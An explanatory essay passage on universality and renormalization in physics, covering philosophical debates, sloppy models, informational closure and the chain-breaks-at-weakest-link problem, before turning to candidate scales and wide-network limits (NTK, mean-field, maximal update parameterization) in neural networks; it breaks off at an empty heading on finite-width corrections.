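Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, extend this argument to simplified models. In one of their examples, a toy fluid is made of particles that hop between the points of a hexagonal lattice and change direction by simple rules when they meet. Water molecules don't hop around a lattice, but averaged over many points, the toy fluid flows down a channel just as water flows down Poiseuille's pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. They argue that the model is explanatory because the details it gets wrong are irrelevant, rather than because it resembles water.

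Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange prefer a simpler account, in which the features that systems share explain their shared behaviour. In both the toy fluid and water, particles interact only at short range, conserve momentum and have suitable symmetries. Fluids and magnets likewise share a dimension and a symmetry. Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) adds that flowing to the same fixed point is itself a shared feature, so Batterman and Rice's account may amount to the one they reject. Lange also sees no reason why an explanation that cites a symmetry must explain why the symmetry is there.

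Batterman replies that Reutlinger and Lange have not explained why those features are the important ones. The history of toy fluids supports this. A 1973 version used a square lattice. Its particles also interacted locally and conserved momentum, and the lattice looked the same after a quarter turn. But the flow depended on its direction relative to the lattice, so it did not obey the Navier–Stokes equations. The hexagonal version, published in 1986, solved the problem. Both versions had symmetry as a listed feature, and it took a calculation to find out how much symmetry was enough.

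The theory of critical points has a similar history. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, note that physicists could already derive shared exponents from mean-field theory before renormalization. But mean-field theory gave the same exponents in two dimensions as in three, while experiments and Onsager's solution showed that they differ. Renormalization had to explain why systems share exponents only within certain classes.

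This brings the two sides closer. Lange allows that an explanation may have to show how the shared features produce the behaviour, and renormalization is the way to show it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether that demonstration is the explanation or part of it. Predicting how a new system will behave requires both the list of features and a reason to trust it.

### From magnets to fluids

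Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, questions whether every form of renormalization supplies that reason. Franklin imagines a traveller in a foreign country who finds that the youngest child in every house sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says it makes the child taller, and another says it keeps the head cool. Each answer might be true, but the traveller would still want to know why all the families do it. Deriving the exponents separately for each material is unsatisfying in the same way.

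Franklin argues that the block-spin method does little better. It starts from a model of a magnet and shows that some of the magnet's details are irrelevant. This supports insensitivity, but the shared-behaviour claim also requires showing that a fluid flows to the same fixed point. Kadanoff's argument connects one magnet to another, and nobody has extended it to fluids. Dividing a fluid into full and empty cells turns it into an Ising model, but only if its molecules sit on a grid, which is a crude picture of a real fluid. The link between magnet and fluid then comes from translating one model into the other, which does not involve renormalization.

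The *field-theoretic* method starts further from the atoms. It uses the order parameter $\phi$, averaged over regions much wider than the atomic spacing but much smaller than the correlation length, and writes the energy as

$$H = \int d^dx \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\zeta^2|\nabla\phi|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta\,\phi^2 + \tfrac{1}{4!}\eta\,\phi^4\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\zeta$, $\theta$ and $\eta$ are constants for a given material and temperature. The first term makes it costly for $\phi$ to vary from place to place, and the other two set the cost of each value of $\phi$. Further differences between materials would appear as extra terms, such as higher powers of $\phi$. By power counting, the coupling of a term $\phi^p$ has

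$$y = p - \frac{d(p-2)}{2}$$

which in three dimensions is $3 - p/2$. The coupling of $\phi^8$ therefore has $y = -1$, and those of higher powers shrink even faster. The coupling of $\phi^6$ is marginal by this estimate, but closer calculation shows that it shrinks too. Odd powers are missing because reversing the sign of $\phi$ must not change the energy. Franklin concludes that any three-dimensional system with this symmetry, and with a single number as its order parameter, should have the Ising exponents, whatever it is made of.

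Batterman answers that this method assumes what it should explain. Its formula leaves out atoms, and physicists chose its terms to fit a particular dimension and symmetry. Someone still has to show that such a sparse description is adequate for iron or carbon dioxide. Batterman thinks block-spin arguments can do this, at least in principle.

Both criticisms seem right. Franklin admits that for most materials nobody has written down the irrelevant terms that distinguish them from other members of their class, and that neither method yet derives universality from the atoms up. This gap matters for fluids. Reversing every spin in a magnet leaves its energy unchanged, but exchanging liquid and vapour is not an exact symmetry of a fluid, so odd powers of $\phi$ should appear in its energy. Calculations indicate that their effects fade near the critical point, and measured exponents agree, but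 this does not follow from the formula alone.

Sullivan points out in *Universality Caused* that there is no general method for finding a system's order parameter $\phi$, so physicists have to consider each new kind of system afresh. According to *Robert W Batterman, A Middle Way*, a review of a later book by Batterman, he holds that such middle-scale variables are the right ones for many-body systems and help to explain why the details are irrelevant.

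### Do the explanations need infinity?

Each coarse-graining step divides the correlation length by a fixed factor. A critical fixed point stays the same under every step, so its correlation length must be infinite, but any real sample of water has a finite one. Batterman argues that renormalization therefore explains universality using something that a theory of finitely many molecules cannot supply. Margaret Morrison went further and took fixed points to reveal something physical that a molecular theory leaves out.

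Jeremy Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta reply that infinite systems are a convenient approximation to large finite ones, in which the behaviour of interest already appears. John Norton similarly calls fixed points "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties". Saatsi and Reutlinger think these replies leave out how the explanation works. They accept, for the sake of argument, that physicists cannot do without fixed points. But in their view, the explanation consists in showing how the exponents depend on dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces. Fixed points are tools for finding that dependence, and they can be indispensable for this purpose without being part of the explanation.

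In *Universality Reduced*, Franklin (2019) tries to explain from the molecules up why a fluid near its critical point looks similar at different scales. As the fluid approaches that point, the energy needed to turn liquid into vapour falls to zero and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress. Bubbles can then grow freely and have no preferred size. Franklin calls the argument heuristic and would not use it to replace renormalization, which gives a simpler explanation that covers more systems.

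A 1,000-fold increase in scale already reduces the slowest-fading irrelevant coupling of the Ising class to about a third of 1% of its original value, which favours the view that infinity is an approximation. Both sides use the same exponents, so settling the dispute would not change any prediction.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance makes it possible to say that details drop out without first settling why. Details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if two conditions hold. They must make no further difference once the macroscopic variables are fixed, and both the details and the macroscopic variables must be able to affect the outcome when nothing is held fixed. The second condition rules out trivial cases such as a planet's colour, which has no effect on its orbit even before the macroscopic variables are fixed.

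Heavy water has an extra neutron in each hydrogen atom, but at about 29 °C it has the same viscosity as ordinary water at 20 °C. With the same pressure difference, the tube from the start of this report would deliver both at the same rate, even though their molecules differ. But predicting when the flow becomes turbulent also requires the density. Heavy water is about 10% denser, so it reaches a given Reynolds number at a lower speed. In *Autonomy generalised*, Robertson calls this kind of independence partial, because only some of the details drop out.

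A theory can also leave out relevant information from a larger scale. Woodward's example is cancer. Genetic changes help to cause tumours, but the stiffness of the surrounding tissue also affects their growth, so a theory that includes only genes is incomplete.

Woodward acknowledges that the definition does not provide a way to find the right macroscopic variables. Renormalization provides one for some problems. But the definition does suggest an experiment that needs no theory of the details. An experimenter can hold the macroscopic variables fixed, vary the details and see whether the outcome changes. The weakness of this experiment is that it covers only the variations someone has tried.

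### Predicting a new case

A chemist in 1945 who had Guggenheim's curve for eight fluids could have predicted the density gap of a ninth by assuming that it followed the same curve. This would have worked well for any fluid with similarly simple molecules, a quarter of a century before Wilson's theory. If the chemist had first needed to prove that the ninth fluid belonged to the same class, they could not have made the prediction. Nobody has a complete derivation from the molecules even now, so requiring such a proof would still rule out almost every prediction about real materials.

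However, a record of similar cases does not show how far the similarity extends. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, which defends Batterman and Rice, asks how anyone would know without renormalization that the toy fluid's match with real fluids is more than "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail".

Rubidium cobalt fluoride is a solid crystal, but its magnetic atoms lie in layers that hardly affect one another. Its measured $\beta$ is about 0.12, close to the 1/8 of the two-dimensional Ising model. Its spins point along a single axis, as in the manganese fluoride crystal that Heller and Benedek studied, so judging by that resemblance alone, one would expect a $\beta$ of about 0.33. As Saatsi and Reutlinger explain, the dimension that matters depends on how the interacting parts are connected, so a block made of separate magnetic sheets counts as two-dimensional.

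Past results therefore support a prediction when the new system differs from the old ones only in ways that have already varied without effect. Guggenheim's fluids had molecules of very different masses, so the prediction was likely to hold for a ninth fluid with heavier molecules. Data from magnets without layers do not support a prediction about a layered magnet in the same way. A new kind of difference requires other evidence that it is harmless, such as a calculation showing that the coupling is irrelevant or an experiment that varies it while holding the macroscopic variables fixed. Such evidence falls well short of proving that the new system belongs to the same class, but it is stronger than a resemblance.

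Even a long record of a system's behaviour may not show that the behaviour is about to change. For example, suppose a magnet's spins can point in any direction but slightly prefer one axis, with a preference about a thousandth as strong as the main coupling. Well away from the critical temperature, the magnetisation follows the Heisenberg exponent of 0.369. But the preference is a relevant coupling, and within very roughly half a per cent of the critical temperature the exponent changes to the Ising value of 0.326. A physicist who knows about the preferred axis can predict the change and estimate where it will happen. Franklin treats the success of such predictions as evidence that the terms in the field-theoretic formula correspond to real features of materials.

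## Systems without a clean gap between scales

Physicists can estimate where a magnet's behaviour will change because they know how each coupling grows or shrinks with scale. They lack such a guide for many other systems. Kaplan considers gaps between scales less typical of biology than of physics because a living thing has many unrelated energies of similar size, such as those of the enzymes involved in one process. The strength of electromagnetism and the masses of the electron and proton roughly explain why the human body is at a few hundred kelvin, but explaining why a person is healthy at 310.5 K and not at 320.5 K takes a thorough knowledge of physiology.

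The cluster of charges from earlier takes many more constants to describe when the gap between scales is lost. For an observer 100 times the cluster's size away, four measured constants were enough for an accuracy of one part in 10,000. At only twice the cluster's size away, each term is about half the one before, so the same accuracy requires 14 terms and 196 constants.

Biologists nevertheless build models with dozens of poorly known constants, and some of these models correctly predict the results of new experiments. Physicists including James Sethna, Mark Transtrum and Benjamin Machta have tried to explain why.

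### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Suppose a sample contains two radioactive substances and a detector records only their combined activity. If each starts with an activity of 1, and they decay at rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ per hour, the total after $t$ hours is

$$y(t) = e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$$

Suppose the true rates are 1 and 1.2, and the experimenter takes readings after one, two and three hours. Raising both rates by 0.1 lowers the readings by up to 0.064, but raising the first to 1.1 and lowering the second to 1.1 changes no reading by more than 0.0045. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) explain that the rates can compensate for each other because the experimenter observes only the sum.

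The *Fisher information matrix* measures how strongly data constrain each combination of parameters. For readings $y_i$ with independent random errors of size $\sigma$, its entries are

$$g_{\mu\nu} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_\mu}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_\nu}$$

Each derivative is the change in a reading per small change in one parameter. (For a model that assigns a probability $P$ to each possible outcome, the entry is the average of $-\partial^2 \log P/\partial\theta_\mu\partial\theta_\nu$.) With an error of 0.01 per reading, the two decay rates give

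$$g \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2309 & 1722 \\ 1722 & 1304 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters that affect the readings independently, and the data determine a combination with eigenvalue $\lambda$ to within about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The larger eigenvalue here is about 3,600, for a combination in which both rates rise together, so the readings determine that combination to within 0.017. The other eigenvalue is about 13, for a combination in which one rate rises as the other falls, so the uncertainty is about 0.28, which is more than the difference between the two rates. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called *stiff*, and those with small ones *sloppy*.

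*Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) extends the problem to 26 decay rates and 26 readings, where the smallest eigenvalue is about $10^{-50}$. Measuring the corresponding combination of decay rates would require repeating the readings more times than there have been seconds since the Big Bang. A *sloppy model* is one whose eigenvalues span many powers of ten and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Researchers have found this pattern in models of insect flight, particle accelerators and the chemistry of cells.

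The best-studied case is a model of how a cell responds to growth factors, with 48 unknown constants fitted to 63 measurements. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the fit left individual constants uncertain by factors of 50 to a million, but the model correctly predicted the results of experiments that nobody had yet done.

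Transtrum and colleagues describe how to shrink such a model. One finds the sloppiest combination of constants, varies the constants along it until some reach zero or infinity, removes those, refits the rest and repeats. This cut the cell model from 48 constants to 12, and from 29 equations to 6, without spoiling its fit or its predictions. One of the 12 combines seven of the original constants. As with viscosity, measuring the large-scale behaviour and reusing the result works better than measuring the 48 constants separately, because a single unmeasured constant can leave the predictions very uncertain.

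### Smooth curves need few numbers

Sloppiness does not depend on a hidden gap between fast and slow processes. When Quinn and colleagues set every rate constant in a sloppy model to 1, its eigenvalues still spread over many powers of ten.

Their explanation is that the predicted curves are smooth. Suppose a prediction is a power series in time, $a_0 + a_1t + a_2t^2 + \dots$, with no coefficient larger than 1 in size. For times between $-T$ and $T$, with $T$ below 1, dropping everything after the first $N$ terms causes an error of at most

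$$\frac{T^N}{1-T}$$

If $T$ is 0.5, ten terms give the whole curve to within 0.002, whether the model has 10 constants or 10,000. Because these ten terms nearly determine the curve, most combinations of the constants can have very little effect on it.

This argument applies to predictions within the range of the data, but not to extrapolation. The samples with decay rates of 1 and 1.2, and of 1.1 and 1.1, are almost impossible to tell apart in the first three hours, but after ten hours the second is 35% less active than the first. Predicting when the sample will be safe to handle therefore requires the combination of decay rates that could not be determined from the early readings.

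*Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023) accepts the mathematics but argues that it explains only part of why science succeeds, because nobody has shown how many real systems produce curves this smooth. It also notes that sloppiness makes a prediction insensitive to errors in the sloppy constants, but not to errors in the equations.

### How coarse observation hides parameters

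In physics, the same pattern can come from a gap between scales. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) studied particles that hop along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the chances of staying put or of moving one, two or three sites to either side. All the particles start at one site, and an observer later counts how many are at each site.

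After one step, the counts are simply the seven parameters, each as easy to measure as the others. After many steps they approach a Gaussian curve, for the reason given by the central limit theorem, and the eigenvalues separate. With no average drift, taking 100 times as many steps before counting changes them as follows:

| What the combination controls | Change in its eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Total number of particles | 1,000 times larger |
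| Drift to one side | 10 times larger |
| Rate of spreading | 10 times smaller |
| Skewness | 1,000 times smaller |

The total can change because the seven chances do not have to add up to 1. The standard equation for diffusion contains only the first three quantities on the list. Skewness can't replace spreading, because particles that hop at random always spread.

The team then simulated an Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the external field and the couplings between nearby spins. When they observed every spin, the two combinations of parameters that were easiest to measure corresponded to the field and the distance from the critical temperature. The others were harder to measure, all to about the same degree. They then observed the same magnet with half the spins hidden in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the rest, and so on. The two leading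 combinations remained almost as easy to measure, while the others became harder to measure at rates set by their renormalization exponents.

*Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) reports that this contrast between relevant and irrelevant combinations does not depend on the choice of parameters. It suggests that researchers could find the relevant combinations in other systems by coarsening the observations and seeing which combinations remain measurable, even if they cannot calculate how the couplings flow.

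Machta and colleagues' two models become sloppy only when they are observed in less than full detail. They trace this sloppiness to the ratio between the scale of the observations and the scale of the parts, which also gives an estimate of how small the neglected effects are. The cell model has no such ratio. Its eigenvalues also decrease steadily without a gap, so there is no clear cutoff between the important parameter combinations and the rest.

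### What a new measurement can expose

The eigenvalues depend partly on arbitrary choices. Transtrum and colleagues note that changing the units of one rate constant changes the eigenvalues but not the predictions. They avoid this problem by measuring how much the predictions can change as a combination of parameters varies over its entire range.

No repair of this kind removes the dependence on what the experimenter measures. Apgar and colleagues searched more than 160,000 possible experiments on the cell model and picked five that should together determine all 48 constants to within 10%. In *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) also chose sets of experiments that probe complementary parts of the same network. On this view, the sloppy constants were always measurable, but biologists had done the wrong experiments.

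White and colleagues simulated the five experiments to see how they would affect the model's predictions. A more detailed, 70-constant model stood in for the real cell. They chose its constants so that the smaller model's simplifications caused errors of no more than 10% in any single reaction. Then they fitted the smaller model to the 7,000 simulated data points. A good fit would have had a total squared error of about 7,000, in units of the measurement noise, but the best they found was above 96,000. To allow for errors that large, they had to widen the model's error bars from 10% to about 40%, which was enough to cover nearly the whole range of possible outcomes.

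That experiment was entirely simulated, but a second case used real data. A model of how irradiated gut cells repair their DNA fitted 19 experiments reasonably well, and the model's own errors were about 0.8 times as large as the measurement noise. After further experiments, most of them chosen to estimate the model's constants more precisely, the ratio rose to 2.0.

In both cases, processes that the model had left out became important in the new experiments. A model's past success therefore supports a new prediction only if that prediction depends on the same stiff combinations as the old data. White and colleagues stress that this is hard to know in advance. An engineer can use a small parameter such as the Knudsen number to check whether a new flow is still within the theory's range, but a sloppy model usually provides no such number.

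### Closure without a gap

There is a more direct way to ask whether a macroscopic description leaves out anything that matters. Let $X$ be the full state of a system and $Z$ a macroscopic variable calculated from it. Rosas and colleagues call $Z$ *informationally closed* if

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}})$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that if you already know the history of $Z$, knowing the microscopic detail doesn't help you predict $Z$ any better. It contains no length, energy or time scale, so it can apply where no gap exists. When closure is only approximate, the difference between the two sides measures the error.

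One example is a gas in two connected chambers. Suppose there are 20 molecules, and each step picks one at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$. With 15 molecules on the left, the chance that the left chamber loses one is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 15/20$, or 37.5%, whichever 15 they are. The number on the left is therefore closed, meaning that knowing which molecules are there wouldn't improve predictions of how that number changes.

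The test can also rule out a plausible variable. Rosas and colleagues show that a magnet's energy is closed if exchanging any two spins leaves the energy unchanged, as when every spin interacts equally with every other. The energy is not closed if only neighbouring spins interact. On a ring of 100 spins, one reversed spin has the same energy as a block of ten reversed spins, but a single flip can restore full alignment only in the first case.

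A variable can pass the test without being useful. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise passes, because nothing in the system helps to predict it. Closure also concerns one variable at a time. Suppose one of the 20 gas molecules is stuck to the wall of the left chamber. With 15 on the left, the chance of losing one falls only from 37.5% to 35%, so the count still predicts the next step fairly well. But the left chamber is now never empty, whereas without the stuck molecule it would be empty about once in a million steps.

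### When details decide the outcome

Dangerously irrelevant couplings, discussed earlier, can affect large-scale behaviour even though they shrink at larger scales. In other systems, small-scale details do not shrink at all, or a single one determines the large-scale result.

*Chaos* makes small differences grow. The population rule that Feigenbaum studied, $x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n)$, is closed, since next year's population depends only on this year's. But at $r = 4$, a small error doubles each year on average. An error of one part in ten billion grows as large as the population in about 33 years, and measuring ten times more precisely adds only about three years. The long-run statistics are much easier to predict. Nobody could say whether the population will be above 0.9 in year 100, but for almost any starting value, it is above 0.9 in about 20% of years.

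Weather is harder still to predict, because the atmosphere contains swirls of every size, from continents down to millimetres, and errors spread faster among the small ones. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that finer observations would extend forecasts by less and less. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest swirl observed adds 0.63 times as much forecast time as the previous halving. The total can't exceed $1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots \approx 2.7$ times the contribution of the largest swirls, however good the instruments.

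Disordered materials can pose a different problem, because large samples of the same material may not behave alike. At very low temperatures, an electron travels through a thin, impure wire as a wave that the impurities scatter repeatedly. As a rough model, suppose each short stretch of wire multiplies the electron's chance of getting through by either 0.9 or 0.5, at random. For 100 stretches, a typical wire has a chance of about $5 \times 10^{-18}$, but the average over many wires is 70 times higher because a few wires with unusually high chances dominate it. Wires commonly differ from the typical value by a factor of about 19 in either direction. For wires four times as long, that factor is about 360.

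The logarithm of the chance, divided by the length, does approach a fixed value as wires get longer, so there is a law for typical wires in terms of that variable. In some other disordered systems, large samples still differ from one another. Amnon Aharony and Brooks Harris showed in 1996 that at the critical point of a diluted Ising magnet, samples vary in how easily a field magnetises them, and the percentage variation does not shrink as the samples get larger.

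The simplest failure needs neither chaos nor waves. Take a chain of 10,000 links whose strengths have a mean of 100 and a spread (standard deviation) of 10. If the strengths follow a Gaussian curve, the weakest link will usually have a strength of about 62, and the chain will break at that load. Now replace one ordinary link with a flawed one of strength 20. The average strength falls by

$$\frac{100 - 20}{10{,}000} = 0.008$$

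and the chain now breaks at 20. Nobody could detect the flaw from the average, which varies by about 0.1 from one batch of links to another. Testing 100 links chosen at random would have a 1% chance of including the bad one. A network's average loss can hide a rare behaviour by the same arithmetic.

The average and spread of the links' strengths don't determine the strength of the chain, even when no link is flawed. If the strengths were spread evenly between 83 and 117, their mean and spread would be nearly the same as for the Gaussian links, but the chain would hold until about 83. Extremes have their own limit theorem. When links come independently from one distribution, the distribution of the weakest link's strength, suitably shifted and rescaled, can approach only one of three families of curves as the chain gets longer. Which family applies depends on how common very weak links are,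 so an engineer has to measure those instead of the typical links. A link with a flaw from some other cause may not follow that distribution.

How the parts combine matters as much as how they vary. If the same 10,000 links hung side by side and shared a load equally, the flawed one would reduce the total strength by only about 0.01%. In a chain, the weakest link sets the strength, and a law for the average link does not yield a law for the weakest. Engineers can still find a bad link without any theory of links by pulling the whole chain harder than it will be pulled in use, provided it is acceptable for the chain to break during the test.

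## What could count as a scale in a neural network

Unlike a chain of links, a neural network has no obvious basic units or neighbours from which a theory can start. Researchers have proposed several quantities that could serve as a scale, as length does in a magnet or energy does in particle physics, but they have not agreed on one.

A network computes in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, each produced by one *unit*. In a plain network, each activation depends on every activation in the layer before. The *width* of a layer is the number of units in it, and the *depth* of the network is the number of layers.

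Noise level is the best candidate for a scale, at least in *diffusion models*, which generate images. Their developers add random noise to photographs in small steps until only noise remains, and train a network to undo each step. In a typical photograph, finer details are fainter, with a contrast roughly proportional to their size. Doubling the noise therefore roughly doubles the size of the smallest detail still visible, so noise level acts as a length. When the network generates an image, the overall composition forms first and the edges and textures later. Greenspan and colleagues consider this one of the clearest examples of renormalization-like behaviour in AI, though not an exact one. In physics, renormalization connects theories of a system in equilibrium, whereas a diffusion model learns to transform individual samples.

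For a language model, the length of a stretch of text could also serve as a scale. Topic and tone persist for pages, while grammar operates within a sentence. But nobody trains a language model to remove short-range detail step by step, the way added noise does in a diffusion model.

Depth is another candidate. In an image classifier, later layers discard details such as the position of a cat's whiskers and keep the fact that there is a cat. But depth does not always run from fine to coarse. A language model's last layers have to restore detail because they must predict the exact next word.

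Greenspan and colleagues class width as a setting, like the learning rate, rather than a scale. Such settings determine the regime but provide no direction along which to coarse-grain. Width is more like the number of molecules in a box than a distance. The remaining candidate, the eigenvalues of a kernel, comes from the theory of very wide networks.

Researchers can also impose a scale from outside. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's activations into recurring patterns, and researchers choose how many. If they choose a larger number, one pattern for "scientist" may split into separate patterns for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The scale they impose need not match any scale the network itself uses.

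### Units, neighbours and competing scales

Many networks use *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights leading into such a unit by 10 and dividing those leading out by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, so the size of a single weight means little by itself. In physics, units of length or energy guide the rescaling after each coarse-graining step, but everything in a network is dimensionless. Greenspan and colleagues say the principles for an equivalent rescaling are still unknown.

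It is equally unclear which parts are close together. If we swap two units in a layer along with their connections, the output stays the same, so their order has no meaning. Language models also use *attention*, which lets a word directly affect any later word, however far away. "Nearby" could refer to neighbouring words or pixels, to related items in the training data, or to inputs that the network treats as similar. If we choose the wrong meaning, coarse-graining would group unrelated things together, as it would if we first shuffled a magnet's spins.

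Even if several of these scales are useful, they need not coincide. The word "not" is a tiny part of a contract by length, but it can reverse the answer to a question about the contract. Greenspan and colleagues suspect that a single natural scale, if one exists, will combine several scales that researchers can already measure.

### Why a wide network starts as a Gaussian process

The clearest success in removing detail from a network does not need a scale in this sense. It relies on large numbers, like the steadiness of pressure in a gas. Take a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of $N$ units:

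$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the weights into and out of unit $i$, and $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU. Before training, all the weights are independent random numbers. For a given input, the output is then a sum of $N$ independent terms divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian across random seeds.

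The fourth cumulant shows how quickly this happens. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights, scaled so that the output has variance 1, it is $15/N$, which is 3 for a width of 5 and 0.015 for a width of 1,000.

The outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian too. A random function with this property is a *Gaussian process*, and when its mean is zero, it is completely determined by its *kernel* $K(x, x')$, the average product of the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. Radford Neal established the result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and later researchers extended it to deeper networks. Two wide networks with different seeds share no weights, but both are draws from the same known distribution of functions.

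### The tangent kernel

Training changes the weights, so it needs a second kernel. The *neural tangent kernel* is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

where the sum runs over all the weights $\theta_p$. It measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Let $u_j$ be the network's output on training example $j$ and $y_j$ the correct answer. With squared-error loss and very small steps,

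$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = -\sum_k \Theta(x_j, x_k)\,(u_k - y_k)$$

This equation is exact for any network, but it is not generally a closed description in terms of the outputs alone, because $\Theta$ usually depends on the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, give the example of a network with two weights, $a$ and $w$, whose output is $aw$. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but $\Theta = a^2 + w^2$ is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. If the correct answer is 2, the second network's output initially rises more than twice as fast.

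In a very wide network, this dependence disappears. The kernel is now an average over $N$ units, so it differs between seeds by only about $1/\sqrt{N}$. It also hardly changes during training, because gradient descent pushes all the weights in directions that help. If each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and each unit's effect on the output carries another factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$, the total effect is

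$$N \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = 1$$

At a width of 10,000, each weight needs to change by only about 1%. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved in 2018 that the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ becomes fixed as the width goes to infinity. The outputs on the training examples then form a closed description, so a researcher can predict how they change without knowing any individual weight.

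The eigenvectors of $\Theta$ are patterns of error that shrink independently, each in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and those with tiny eigenvalues hardly at all, so the eigenvalues are a candidate for a scale.

The seed still matters for inputs outside the training set. A wide network begins as a random function, and training removes that randomness on the training examples but only partly on other inputs, so two seeds can give different answers on the same new input. The theory predicts how far apart those answers are likely to be.

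### The price of a fixed kernel

If each weight barely changes, the activations in the hidden layers barely change either. The network keeps the random features it started with and learns only how to combine them. Simon and colleagues call this regime *lazy* and note that predictions based on it often overestimate how much data a network needs.

*Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language* (Ringel, 2025) gives an example of why. Suppose the correct answer depends on only one direction in the input, through a linear term and a small cubic term. With a fixed kernel that treats all directions alike, learning the linear term doesn't help with the cubic one. For inputs with 50 dimensions, there are about 22,000 independent cubic patterns, and the kernel method needs enough data to determine them all. A network that can change its features uses the linear term to find the direction,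 which reduces learning the cubic term to a one-dimensional problem.

The fixed-kernel limit also requires the width to be much larger than the number of training examples, which Ringel calls very unrealistic. Large language models have widths in the thousands or tens of thousands. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), efficient training uses a number of text tokens (words or parts of words) proportional to the number of weights, and both typically lie between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$.

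The limit still describes some real cases. In 2020 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues found that fixed-kernel methods classified images better than finite plain networks, but worse than finite convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, is close to the lazy regime.

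### A wide limit that learns features

A small change to the formula gives a different limit. Divide the sum by $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

The starting output now shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. To produce an output of ordinary size, the weights must change by an amount comparable to their starting values, so the features change too. Researchers call this the *mean-field* limit.

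Individual weights are not needed here either. The output depends only on how the units are distributed over the possible values of $a$ and $w$, and how that distribution changes depends only on the distribution itself. The description is therefore closed, but a whole distribution contains far more information than a pressure and a volume. Since the random starting function has vanished, infinitely wide networks with different seeds learn the same function.

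Which regime applies depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three. When the researchers multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. Simon and colleagues compare the difference to bending metal, which springs back after a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one.

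The *maximal update parameterization* extends the feature-learning limit to deep networks. It specifies how each layer's starting weights and learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) should vary with width so that every layer keeps learning features. With the Adam optimizer, for example, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. A hidden unit adds up $N$ contributions, which training pushes in the same direction, so their sum changes by about $N$ times the step. If the width increases from 256 to 8,192, the learning rate for hidden layers should therefore fall by a factor of 32.

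After this correction, the best setting for a small network is close to the best setting for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues showed this in 2022 with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

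This is a practical success for the measure-once claim, because a constant measured on a small system works well on a much larger one. It covers only the training settings, not what the trained model does. The theory also does not fully explain why it works, because a proof about infinite width does not show how quickly the best settings stabilise as width grows. Simon and colleagues cite only partial explanations, based on a few properties of the weight matrices that settle down early.

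Some exact results exist for networks between the narrow and infinitely wide cases. Barbier and colleagues studied networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, with about as many training examples as weights. A "student" network learned from examples produced by a "teacher" of the same design. Barbier and colleagues found that a few summary quantities, such as the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's, describe what the best possible student has learned. With enough data, the student's units abruptly begin to match individual units of the teacher. In tests with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, this student did better than a model with fixed random features and about three times as many parameters. However, they found the best student by starting from weights close to the teacher's, and ordinary training methods can get stuck at worse solutions. The teacher's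 weights were random, so the results do not directly cover natural data.

### Corrections for finite width

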